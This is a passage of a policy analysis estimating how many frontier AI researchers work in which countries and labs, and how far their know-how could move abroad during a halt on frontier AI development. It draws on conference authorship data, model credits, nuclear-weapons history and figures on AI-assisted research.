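A quarter of the authors in the Carnegie Endowment's sample, about 2,590 people, work outside the two largest countries. Nearly 600 of them, also about 23%, took their first degree in China. Any of the countries where they work could take in researchers during a halt, but the research communities there are small.

South Korea has 487 authors, or 4.7% of the sample, the most of any single country listed after China and the United States. It keeps 77% of the researchers it trains, and the percentages imply that only about 35 of the 487 took their first degree abroad. KAIST, a science and technology university, rose from 15th to third in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions. In MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, which breaks down the 2022 results, KAIST already appeared to be the main reason the country kept its researchers.

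Singapore has 271 authors, a lot for a city of about six million people. Its two main universities, the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University, rose from 25th and 29th place in 2022 to 13th and 16th in 2025. By contrast, Singapore appeared to lose 65% of its top-tier researchers between 2019 and 2022 in MacroPolo's regional figures. MacroPolo warned that these regional samples could be very small, so the newer and larger count deserves more weight.

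Britain's share of authors has been about steady. It was 4% in 2019, according to Econlib's summary of MacroPolo's results, and in 2025 it was 3% in the Carnegie Endowment's sample and 4% of the lead authors The Economist counted. MacroPolo found that Britain and Switzerland depended heavily on foreign researchers in 2022. It also found that most of Europe's top-tier researchers outside universities worked for American companies, at labs such as Google DeepMind in London and Google's lab in Zurich.

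The rest of Europe's share of training fell more sharply than its share of employment. Its share of first degrees fell from 18% in 2019 to 6.4% in 2025, while its share of workplaces fell from 10% to 6.9%. State of European Tech's *Where do top-tier AI researchers work today?* (2020) calculated that in 2019, 22% had studied in Europe, including Britain, but only 14% worked there. By 2025 continental Europe employed slightly more authors than it had trained, 706 against about 660. Some of this apparent reversal may come from how the studies assign people to countries, because the 2019 workplace figures counted employees of an American company's European lab as working in the United States.

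Canada had 6% of workplaces in 2019, more than Britain. The Economist counted 140 lead authors there in 2025, or 2.4%. The two measures aren't quite comparable, but a fall of that size probably reflects a real decline in share. A Canadian job would be among the easiest for someone leaving an American lab to take without moving far, but few top researchers already work there.

India's share of top researchers' first degrees fell from 8% to 4% between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all of its top researchers worked abroad in 2019, but about a fifth had stayed in India by 2022. India still had only 28 lead authors at the 2025 conference, fewer than Switzerland, Israel or the Netherlands, and no institution in the Carnegie Endowment's top 30.

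Researchers worldwide seem to have become less likely to work outside the country where they took their first degree. MacroPolo found that 42% did so in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. In 2025, the share was 28% among those trained in China, the United States, Europe and South Korea, based on the Carnegie Endowment's retention rates. Those places trained 83% of the sample, so even if everyone else worked abroad, the overall share would be about 40%. The main cause of the decline is that Chinese-trained authors are now the majority, and most of them work in China.

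### What the conference misses

NeurIPS authorship probably overstates how much of the world's frontier AI work happens in China. One reason is that scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, as The Economist points out. The pressure now reaches undergraduates. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026) reports on an appeal for "slow research" that asked university teachers not to judge applicants for graduate school by how many papers they had published. If Chinese students and academics send more of their work to NeurIPS than equally able Americans do, the authorship counts will include more of them.

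China's AI researchers are also younger on average. Digital Science told The Economist that 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. That figure covers a broader group than NeurIPS authors, but if NeurIPS has a similar pattern, a larger share of China's 41% than of Western authors have yet to work on a large training run.

The other problem is that the leading American labs are secretive, while Chinese companies tend to release their models openly and publish papers about them. In 2022, three of the ten institutions with the most NeurIPS authors were companies: Google (in first place), Microsoft and Meta. By 2025, Google had dropped to seventh and was the only company left in the top ten. It fell because Chinese universities grew, and probably also because it decided to publish less.

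MacroPolo's 2022 results show the same pattern in a much more selective group, roughly the top 2% of researchers. According to MIT Technology Review, 26% of that group came from China and 28% from the United States, compared with 47% and 18% of the broader top 20%. But China's share of the top 2% had risen from about a tenth in only three years, so the 2022 figure may already be well out of date.

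A fairly small number of researchers missing from the counts could change which country ranks first. The Carnegie Endowment's shares, applied to all 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, put about 1,650 more researchers in China than in the United States, while The Economist's shares put about 1,300 more there. If American labs employ at least that many more non-publishing researchers of similar ability than Chinese labs do, the United States is level or ahead.

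## Counting the people inside frontier labs

Some of the researchers missing from the conference counts appear in the credits that labs publish with their models. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors in total. These lists are better than conference programmes for identifying who has frontier know-how, because the people on them have helped build a frontier model and learned things that labs don't publish.

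Academic records are a poor way to find these people. When the Hoover Institution first studied DeepSeek's authors, in April 2025, their median citation count was 249. A year later it was 681, partly because other researchers quickly began citing the work DeepSeek published in 2025. A search for highly cited scientists in early 2025 would have missed many of the people behind DeepSeek's models.

Company headcounts have the opposite problem, because they include nearly everyone. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees as of 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At least 82% of those employees therefore joined after 2024, so even a complete staff list from the end of that year would miss most of them.

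Most of the 5,300 aren't researchers, either. Revelio Labs, in *How many employees does Anthropic have*, estimates from public professional profiles that 29% work in engineering and the rest in sales, marketing, finance and operations. That would be about 1,540 engineers, including both those who build billing systems and those who train models. The estimate is rough, since Revelio's count of Anthropic employees for the end of 2024 was 1,341, which is 43% more than the company's own figure.

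Published headcounts also go out of date quickly. Anderson's *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (2026) lists 5,000 employees for OpenAI and 1,500 for Anthropic as of April 2026, though Revelio already put Anthropic at about 4,000 by then. It also lists Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, with 20 employees and a $32 billion valuation. Investors evidently think a very small group can hold a lot of valuable know-how.

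The credits suggest that a few hundred people contribute to a frontier model at a lab like OpenAI or DeepSeek. If ten labs worldwide each had 300 to 500 such people, the total would be 3,000 to 5,000, near the bottom of Scher and colleagues' range of "thousands or tens of thousands". But ten is a guess, each lab decides whom to credit, and a company as large as Google may have many more contributors.

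### The Meta and OpenAI lists

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that named 11 researchers joining the new unit. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, by Metz and Tan of The New York Times, which saw the memo.

Fortune (2025) printed the text. It is unusually good evidence about know-how because Zuckerberg described what each recruit had built. Trapit Bansal had helped create OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering. Shuchao Bi had co-created the voice mode of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and led the company's multimodal post-training, the later stage of training for models that handle images and sound as well as text. Huiwen Chang had co-created GPT-4o's image generation.

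Metz and Tan also describe all 11 as educated in other countries, but that can't mean they all studied only abroad. Bansal earned a degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and then a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to NDTV's *Names Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed*.

Eleven people are too few to represent Meta, let alone every American lab, and the memo didn't include all the recruits. Palazzolo and Huang count 14 researchers hired by then, mostly from OpenAI, in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*. Depending on where the other three were born, the share born in China could be from 50% to 71%. Selection is a bigger problem. Meta chose the people it most wanted, and the list contains only those who agreed to change employers, many for enormous sums. They are probably more willing to move than the average frontier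 researcher.

A social media user soon posted a longer list of 44 people, saying it came from an anonymous Meta employee. NDTV reports that half of the 44 were from China and about 70% were researchers. About 40% had come from OpenAI, 20% from Google DeepMind and 15% from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The Economist also cites a leaked list, presumably the same one, on which half the people were from China.

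This list is weaker evidence than the memo. It comes from an anonymous claim, and "from China" could refer to birthplace, nationality or first degree. It also isn't an independent check on the memo, because at least one person, Bansal, is on both. If all 11 of the memo's recruits are among the 44, and "from China" means born there, then 15 of the other 33 (45%) were born in China.

Metz and Tan offer two other signs of how much Meta depends on foreign researchers. New hires in its AI division hear a joke that they should know both Hack, the company's own programming language, and Mandarin. Meta also received approvals in 2025 for about 6,300 H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, more than any company except Amazon. But the visas cover the whole company, and most probably went to people who don't work on frontier models.

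The Economist's figure for OpenAI is much lower. Of the 483 GPT-5 contributors, 15%, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The 483 included marketing, design and leadership staff as well as AI researchers.

The 15% at OpenAI and the 50% at Meta can both be true, partly because the two groups may have different mixes of jobs. If half of the 483 people counted at OpenAI were researchers, and all 72 people with a Chinese degree were among them, then 30% of the researchers (72 of 242) would have a Chinese degree.

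The other reason is that a count of Chinese degrees, like the conference trackers, misses people born in China who studied only in the United States. *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* describes this group as very large. If a third of OpenAI's China-born researchers had no Chinese degree, the count would rise from 72 to 108 and the share to 45%, almost the same as on Meta's list.

Those assumptions are favourable. If 70% of the GPT-5 contributors were researchers, as on the Meta list, the same steps would give only 32%. The companies may therefore really differ, which wouldn't be surprising, since Meta was recruiting a few dozen specialists while OpenAI was crediting several hundred people who already worked there.

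In assessing a halt, 15% is best treated as a lower limit on the share of GPT-5 contributors with personal ties to China. Applying Meta's 50% to other labs would be a mistake. In the conference counts, about 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university, but the share among OpenAI's researchers is probably lower. For it to reach 35%, no more than 206 of the 483 GPT-5 contributors could be researchers.

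### Immigrant founders and staff

Founders are much easier to identify than staff. Anderson's brief for the National Foundation for American Policy, an immigration research group, lists three immigrants among OpenAI's founders: Elon Musk from South Africa, Sutskever from Canada and Wojciech Zaremba from Poland. It also lists Jack Clark, from Britain, among Anthropic's founders. Musk also founded SpaceX, which now includes his AI lab, xAI. The brief omits Google DeepMind because it covers only privately held American companies.

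The Institute for Progress found in *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) that 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI startups had at least one immigrant founder. The report gives Sutskever's origin as the Soviet Union rather than Canada. Either is defensible, since he was born in the Soviet Union and later lived in Canada, but of the two he could return only to Canada, because the Soviet Union no longer exists.

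"At least one" makes the immigrant share sound larger than it may be. If a share p of all founders are immigrants, and each company has three founders drawn at random, the share of companies with at least one immigrant founder is

1 − (1 − p)³

which reaches 60%, the Institute for Progress's result, when p is only 26%. The figure also doesn't describe who works at these companies today. Musk and Sutskever both left OpenAI years ago.

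Anthropic's IPO filing contains no count of the staff affected by limits on immigration, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). The company warned investors that such limits could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). In a 2023 letter to the American government, it said it used H-1B visas to fill some jobs requiring advanced skills.

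Immigrants probably make up a large share of the labs' research staff. Anderson calculates that international students make up 80% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities, and labs recruit many of their researchers from graduate school. No list of American lab staff is broad and detailed enough to measure the share directly, so the best substitute is the conference result that about two-thirds of authors working in the United States earned their first degree abroad.

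### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek names the researchers on its papers, so this Chinese lab can be studied in more detail than most American ones. In a study published with Stanford in June 2026, the Hoover Institution traced the past affiliations of everyone named on the company's seven main papers, up to the April 2026 paper on its V4 model.

| Recorded affiliations | Authors | Share of those with known affiliations |
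|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese institutions | 145 | 53.5% |
| At least one American institution | 80 | 29.5% |
| Other foreign institutions, but no American ones | 46 | 17.0% |
| Unknown | 85 | – |

The headline figure is uncertain because 85 authors have unknown affiliations. If none of them had spent their whole career at Chinese institutions, the China-only share of all 356 authors would be 41%, and if all of them had, it would be 65%. The upper half of that range seems more likely, because people without a traceable record are probably young, and a young researcher at a Chinese company has most likely trained in China.

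A core group of 31 people, whom the Hoover researchers call the Key Team, appears on all seven papers. Only ten of them have a purely Chinese record, so as many as 21 (68%) may have some foreign experience, compared with 46.5% of all authors with known affiliations. The people who have stayed longest, and so have had the most time to acquire tacit knowledge, seem to have more foreign connections than their colleagues.

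The core group also looks stable. A year earlier, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek*, by Zegart and Johnston, found 31 people credited on all five of the company's first papers. The 31 people on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, so they are the same people unless the researchers changed how they matched names. None of them dropped off the author lists between the two studies, while American labs were spending heavily to hire one another's staff. Some may still have left DeepSeek, because a company can credit former employees.

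This seems to conflict with The Economist's report that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China. But those contributors aren't necessarily the same people as the Key Team, and a researcher can have an American affiliation without an American degree. For example, a student with only Chinese degrees might have spent a year visiting an American university and listed it on a paper.

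Some of the foreign affiliations may also be mistakes. The 2025 study took its data from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that uses software to match papers to authors. Many different Chinese names are identical in Latin letters, so OpenAlex may sometimes combine two people's careers. That would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are.

DeepSeek's own labels for contributors are no more reliable. Zegart and Johnston found that the company changed them from one paper to the next, so a "core contributor" to one model may not be comparable with a core contributor to another. Counting appearances on papers avoids this problem but favours long-serving staff, so even a brilliant engineer who joined in 2025 couldn't be on the Key Team.

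The list of 356 is not a list of current DeepSeek staff either. Some of the contributors have probably left, and others may never have been more than outside collaborators. Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China and the rest ended up elsewhere.

Even with these faults, the study makes it hard to argue that DeepSeek, China's best-known AI lab, depends on people trained in America. More than half of the authors with a traceable record have never had a foreign affiliation, and most of the 80 with American experience now work in China. If the United States halted, DeepSeek could continue with the experienced team it already has, without hiring anyone from an American lab. The 80 with American experience would probably find it easiest to get work abroad if China halted.

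The proportions at DeepSeek may not hold for other Chinese labs. Moonshot AI is also a young company, but Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are huge companies that operate in many countries, so their researchers could have quite different backgrounds.

### American labs' offices abroad

An American halt limited to American territory would leave the labs' foreign offices free to continue. OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). They were contributing to GPT-5.2 and the company's coding assistant, Codex, so at least some of them have frontier know-how. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research,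 as City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* reports.

By April OpenAI employed about 200 people in London, including engineers and sales staff, and had secured an office there for 544 that is due to open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. If researchers remained 15% of the total, a full office would have about 80 of them. There might well be more, since OpenAI describes the site as a research hub.

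Anthropic's foreign staff are harder to count. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025) mentions more than 100 planned hires for Dublin, London and Zurich. The Zurich office reportedly focuses on research. By June 2026, according to Revelio, 74.4% of Anthropic's employees were in North America and 8.9% were in Northern Europe, a region that normally includes Britain and Ireland. Northern, Western and Southern Europe together accounted for about 560 people.

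That number may be too high. Revelio also places 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, with median pay of $14,000 a year. Anthropic is unlikely to have that many staff there at that salary, so some of the profiles probably belong to contractors or people who have never worked for the company.

Google DeepMind is far larger than either. City AM reports that DeepMind has about 2,000 staff in Britain, compared with OpenAI's 30 researchers, but the 2,000 includes people who don't do research.

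The next table uses these figures to roughly estimate the number of researchers. For Anthropic, the low case is the 15% found at OpenAI's London office, and the high case is Anthropic's own share of engineers, 29%. The shares for Google DeepMind are assumptions based on other companies. The low case is Anthropic's 29% rounded up to 30%, and the high case is the 70% share of researchers on Meta's leaked list.

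| Lab and place | Staff | Share doing research | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Britain | 2,000 | 30–70% | 600–1,400 |
| Anthropic, Europe | 560 | 15–29% | 80–160 |
| OpenAI, London | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Total | 2,760 | – | 710–1,590 |

A halt limited to American territory would therefore miss roughly 700 to 1,600 researchers at these three labs. The number could be higher, because the table leaves out Google's lab in Zurich, Meta's researchers in Europe and every office in Canada and Asia. It could also be lower, because some of Google DeepMind's scientists work on subjects such as biology and weather forecasting rather than frontier models.

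The effect would vary greatly between companies. OpenAI has 30 researchers in London out of 5,000 employees, and they would probably struggle to continue without their colleagues in San Francisco. Google would still have its AI lab's headquarters, with senior researchers and established teams. It would be much better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to continue frontier work abroad, if the law let it fund the work and it had enough chips outside the United States.

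Britain's decision would do more to close this gap than any other country's. In both the low and high cases, about 90% of the researchers in the table work in Britain for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and some of Anthropic's European staff are in London too. If Britain joined the halt, at most about 160 of these researchers would be free to continue where they were.

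## Turning headcounts into frontier know-how

The 700 to 1,600 researchers in Europe whom an American halt might not cover differ in what they know. A few could probably lead a large training run right away, while others have spent two years improving one part of the process and know little about the rest. How much each would add to a lab abroad depends on what they know and whether the lab could learn it without hiring anyone.

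According to Physics Today, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols, and can therefore store it or send it to strangers. They call all other knowledge tacit. Frontier AI labs publish some of their explicit knowledge and keep the rest secret. Frontier know-how includes both this secret knowledge and tacit skills.

### What a training run draws on

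Most of the decisions in a large training run draw on all three kinds of knowledge.

| Decision | Published | Written but secret | Tacit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which design to use | Most basic designs | The lab's own variations, including the failures | A sense of which new ideas deserve a test |
| How big to make the model | General rules | Curves fitted to the lab's own data | Whether to trust those curves at a much larger size |
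| What data to use | Some filtering methods | The exact mixture and its order | An eye for bad data |
| How to spread the work over thousands of chips | Basic techniques and some free software | The lab's own code | Knowing where the code tends to break |
| What to do if the run goes wrong | A few accounts of past failures | Logs and instructions from earlier runs | Diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before |
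| How to refine the model afterwards | Outlines of the methods | Practice tasks and the programs that grade them | Telling a good answer from one that merely scores well |

Take the size of the model. For a standard design, engineers estimate the operations in a run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A budget of 10^25 operations would pay for 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, or for 200 billion parameters and about 8 trillion tokens. Anyone can look up general advice on the split. But the best split depends on the data, so a lab trains a series of small models and draws a curve through the results. The curve fits on one page, and the lab keeps it secret. Then somebody has to decide whether a curve from small models will hold for one a hundred times larger,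 with many millions of dollars at stake. People presumably get better at this by having been wrong before.

Published knowledge crosses borders without anyone changing jobs. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives, gives the example of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a design that reduces how much computing power and memory a model needs. Other Chinese labs, such as Z.ai, have adopted it.

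There is also some evidence of how much valuable know-how labs could write down. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators see internal data, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A small team of evaluators spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic may have been overcautious. But if outsiders could learn things in 11 weeks that would help a rival, some frontier know-how doesn't take years of apprenticeship to acquire.

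Secrets like these don't add up across people the way headcounts do. The first recruit who knows a lab's data mixture brings nearly all its value, and the next ten who know it add almost nothing. Suppose each researcher at a lab knows a random 5% of its secrets. If n of them join a foreign lab, the share of the secrets they can be expected to bring is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 40% for ten people, 92% for fifty and 99% for a hundred. If the lab had 500 researchers and 90% of them stayed at home, the fifty who left would still know nearly all its secrets between them. Trade-secret law forbids them to pass these on, but they can't forget them. Tacit skill is different, because another experienced engineer adds an extra pair of hands even if a colleague has the same skills.

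### Could a country forget how to do it?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. They disagreed with the usual view that nuclear disarmament can never be permanent because the physics is in the textbooks. Designing a bomb, they said, also takes skills that designers pass on in person. If nobody practised those skills for, say, two generations, the skills would die with the people who had them, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to work much of it out again, even with the old drawings.

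Part of their evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The basic physics was largely in place by 1943, and many of the extra people worked on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles.

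MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. New designers took five years to become useful and as many as ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it had about seventy.

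The remaining evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

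The slow copies are weak evidence because both countries also had to produce plutonium, and the Soviet Union did so in an economy devastated by war, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from missing skills. The interviews are also weak evidence, since experienced designers have an interest in believing that nobody can replace them. But it is hard to find another explanation for the growth of Los Alamos.

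For an existing AI model, the argument mostly fails. Fuchs's papers were instructions for making something, whereas a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are the finished product. Anyone with the stolen file, enough chips and suitable software can run an exact copy of the model without any of its makers' skill. The argument is stronger for the next model, because the weights don't include the data mixture, the training code or the results of failed experiments.

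Even there, lost skills would probably come back faster than in bomb design. Weapons designers couldn't put instruments where they most wanted them without making the bomb fail. AI engineers can record almost anything that happens in a run and repeat small experiments cheaply. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model estimated by the research group Epoch AI to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. AI clearly doesn't require an apprenticeship of five to ten years, at least when a lab can hire experienced people.

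MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded several limits to their argument, which apply more strongly to AI. Knowing that a task is possible saves a lot of effort. Soviet physicists could concentrate on plutonium because they knew that a plutonium bomb had worked, and a lab can likewise save months if it learns which of two training methods failed at scale. Neighbouring industries also preserve skills. Nuclear power stations preserve skill in handling plutonium, and smaller, legal training runs would preserve skill in training AI. A crude bomb might also need less skill than a sophisticated one, and an AI lab can partly compensate for a mediocre recipe by using more chips.

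MacKenzie's book describes an episode close to what a halted lab would face. The United States stopped nuclear tests for about three years from 1958, and designers came to rely more on their computer programs, especially as some senior people left. When testing resumed, a test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their warheads. A lab that paused its large training runs for three years would still have its curves from small models but no recent large run to check them against. Its staff could become overconfident in the same way, and so could emigrants who spent those years somewhere without enough chips.

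Physical materials may limit who can build frontier AI more than the loss of know-how does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that each internationally controlled type of nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions.

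### How many people could lead a frontier run

Naveen Rao, vice president of AI at the data company Databricks in 2025, has given a much lower figure than Scher and colleagues' "thousands or tens of thousands". The Blaze quotes him as saying that perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the deep expertise involved. In December 2024 he compared the search for top researchers to looking for the basketball star LeBron James, according to The Ringer (2025). His figure is the impression of an executive who knows the job market, not a count, and "deep expertise" isn't quite the same as being able to lead a training run.

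We can roughly check the figure of 200 people in two ways, by company and by training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* puts the number of companies that international rules would need to cover at five to ten. That would mean 20 to 40 people at each, and DeepSeek's stable core group, with 31, falls within that range. Epoch AI, extrapolating from past trends, expects about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. With ten leaders per run, that makes 300 people if each leads only one run, or 150 if each leads two.

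| Group | Basis | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People with deep expertise | Rao's impression, quoted by The Blaze | About 200 |
| Leaders of runs above 10^26 operations | Epoch AI's projection, with an assumed ten leaders per run | 150–300 |
| People credited on frontier models | Published credits, with an assumed ten labs | 3,000–5,000 |
| People able to do the research a treaty would restrict | Scher and colleagues' judgement | Thousands or tens of thousands |

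The agreement between the top two rows is only weak evidence for their estimates, because the figure of ten leaders per run is a guess. The rows describe different groups, so they don't contradict one another. A reasonable reading is that a few hundred people could lead a frontier run today, several thousand have worked on one, and many more could learn.

The number of people with this experience grows quickly if nobody halts. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models trained with over 10^26 operations by the start of 2030. At ten leaders each, that would mean up to 2,000 people. A run of that size would be well below the frontier by then, but a country that wants to stop others from matching today's models would still face a growing pool of people who know how to build them.

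### One recruit or a whole team

Meta is the clearest case of a company paying heavily for individual experts. Its 2025 recruits had built some of OpenAI's best-known systems, and The Ringer reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said some of Meta's offers were worth $100 million. Meta also had plenty of chips and money, but nearly a year and a half later the leaders were still Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hiring star researchers evidently doesn't guarantee a place at the front, though the recruits may have narrowed the gap, and nobody knows how Meta would have done without them.

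Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together in 2021, and several had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. They already knew how to work together and shared ideas about what to try, but they also needed billions of dollars from investors and many later hires to make Anthropic a frontier lab. xAI's founders came from several companies, yet it trained a very large model within two years, which suggests a team doesn't have to move intact. DeepSeek got close to the frontier with a team most of whose members had worked only in China.

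A newer company, Ineffable Intelligence, may provide another test of whether a small group can build a frontier lab around itself, though it is too early to know the result. The company has four or five senior researchers, most of them founders, according to FutureSearch. Its chief executive, David Silver, used to lead reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at Google DeepMind.

The cases suggest that a new lab needs people who cover every part of the work, while an established lab may need only a few who fill its gaps. To see how much this matters, imagine a lab with eight essential specialties and ten experts in each. If each expert has a 10% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves from every specialty is

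(1 − 0.9^10)^8 ≈ 3%

If the chance of leaving is 30% instead of 10%, the chance that the people who leave include a complete team rises to about 80%, which is about 25 times as high. But a foreign lab that already has six of the eight specialties needs only the other two, and even if the chance of leaving is 10%, it has a 42% chance of finding both among the people who leave.

Departures wouldn't be random, because friends leave together and a well-funded recruiter would target the missing specialties, as Meta seems to have done. Both make a complete team easier to assemble than the formula implies. An estimate that multiplies the number of people by their average know-how will therefore overstate the danger from a few scattered leavers starting afresh, and understate it when an organised group leaves or when the destination is a lab like DeepSeek.

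Outside China, somebody would have to create a destination for researchers leaving American labs. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a partnership of AI "bridge powers" could feasibly build frontier models. If they are right, the partnership could give those researchers the colleagues and chips they would otherwise lack.

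### How quickly secrets lose value

A secret recipe is worth something only until other labs discover it or find something better. Scher and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how long that takes. If better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, a rival that is L years behind in its methods needs 3^L times as much computing as the leader. Suppose the leader halts and a researcher joins the rival t years later. The most that the old recipes can save is a factor of

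3^(L − t)

as long as t is less than L. After that they are worth nothing.

| Time between the halt and the researcher's arrival | Rival six months behind | Rival two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| Six months | None | 5.2 times |
| One year | None | 3 times |
| Two years | None | None |

These are upper limits, because part of any real lead comes from chips rather than methods. They also assume that the rival keeps improving at the usual rate. The two leads are Scher and colleagues' estimates for a halt by the United States alone and for a halt that China joined. A joint halt leaves fewer capable rivals, but a departing researcher's secrets would be worth more to each of them and stay useful for longer.

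Delaying researchers' moves is therefore very useful against a close rival. Some AI companies already put departing staff on garden leave, a paid period before they may start work elsewhere, and FutureSearch expects leave of 6 to 12 months to delay senior hires at new labs. If a Chinese rival were six months behind an American lab, six months of leave would cover the lab's whole lead. It would do much less to protect tacit skill, which doesn't become obsolete each time somebody improves the recipe.

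Papers and open models, whose weights anyone can download, also reduce how much a lab gains from hiring any one researcher. Chan also notes that Chinese labs are much more open about their work than American ones. Americans who moved to China would therefore bring more unpublished knowledge than Chinese researchers who moved to the United States. A Chinese halt would also stop the free research that labs elsewhere now use, though work already published would remain available.

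*Distillation* is a way to get some of a model's abilities without knowing how it was trained. A lab sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns against their models, some run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them.

Chan told the committee that distillation helps only up to a point and doesn't fully explain Chinese labs' progress. That seems right, because a model trained on another's answers picks up what those answers contain, but its makers don't learn how to run a bigger training run or invent a better method. Distillation therefore replaces much of what a recruit knows about refining a finished model, but rather little of what they know about building the next one. During a halt, the models being distilled would also stop improving.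 If the halted companies kept selling access to them, foreign labs could keep distilling them until they had roughly caught up, but would then need their own ideas.

### When AI does more of the research

AI increasingly does part of the research that we have so far assumed people do. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's coding agents. These are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

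More surprisingly, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Watching a run for trouble had looked like a good example of tacit skill, while writing code looks like very explicit work. Perhaps most monitoring is routine, and a person still has to step in when something strange happens. But an AI model may also be able to learn a skill that people can't put into words, if it has enough examples.

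METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate, but this figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other labs' models. The evaluators tentatively attribute about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Taken literally, these figures imply that Anthropic would work at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with 2.0 times with it, so a researcher who lost the tools would drop to about 60% of the present pace.

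Few emigrants would lose access to AI models altogether. METR also tests models that anyone can pay to use, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. Emigrants would lose the advantage of a lab's internal model over the best one available abroad. Money could be a bigger obstacle. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At that rate, one person would use almost $6 million worth over 250 working days.

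Will human know-how stay scarce? Thomas Kwa, of METR, has argued that faster coding can add only so much, because researchers also do work that isn't coding. He says that others at METR disagree. If h is the share of a researcher's time that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the overall gain is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

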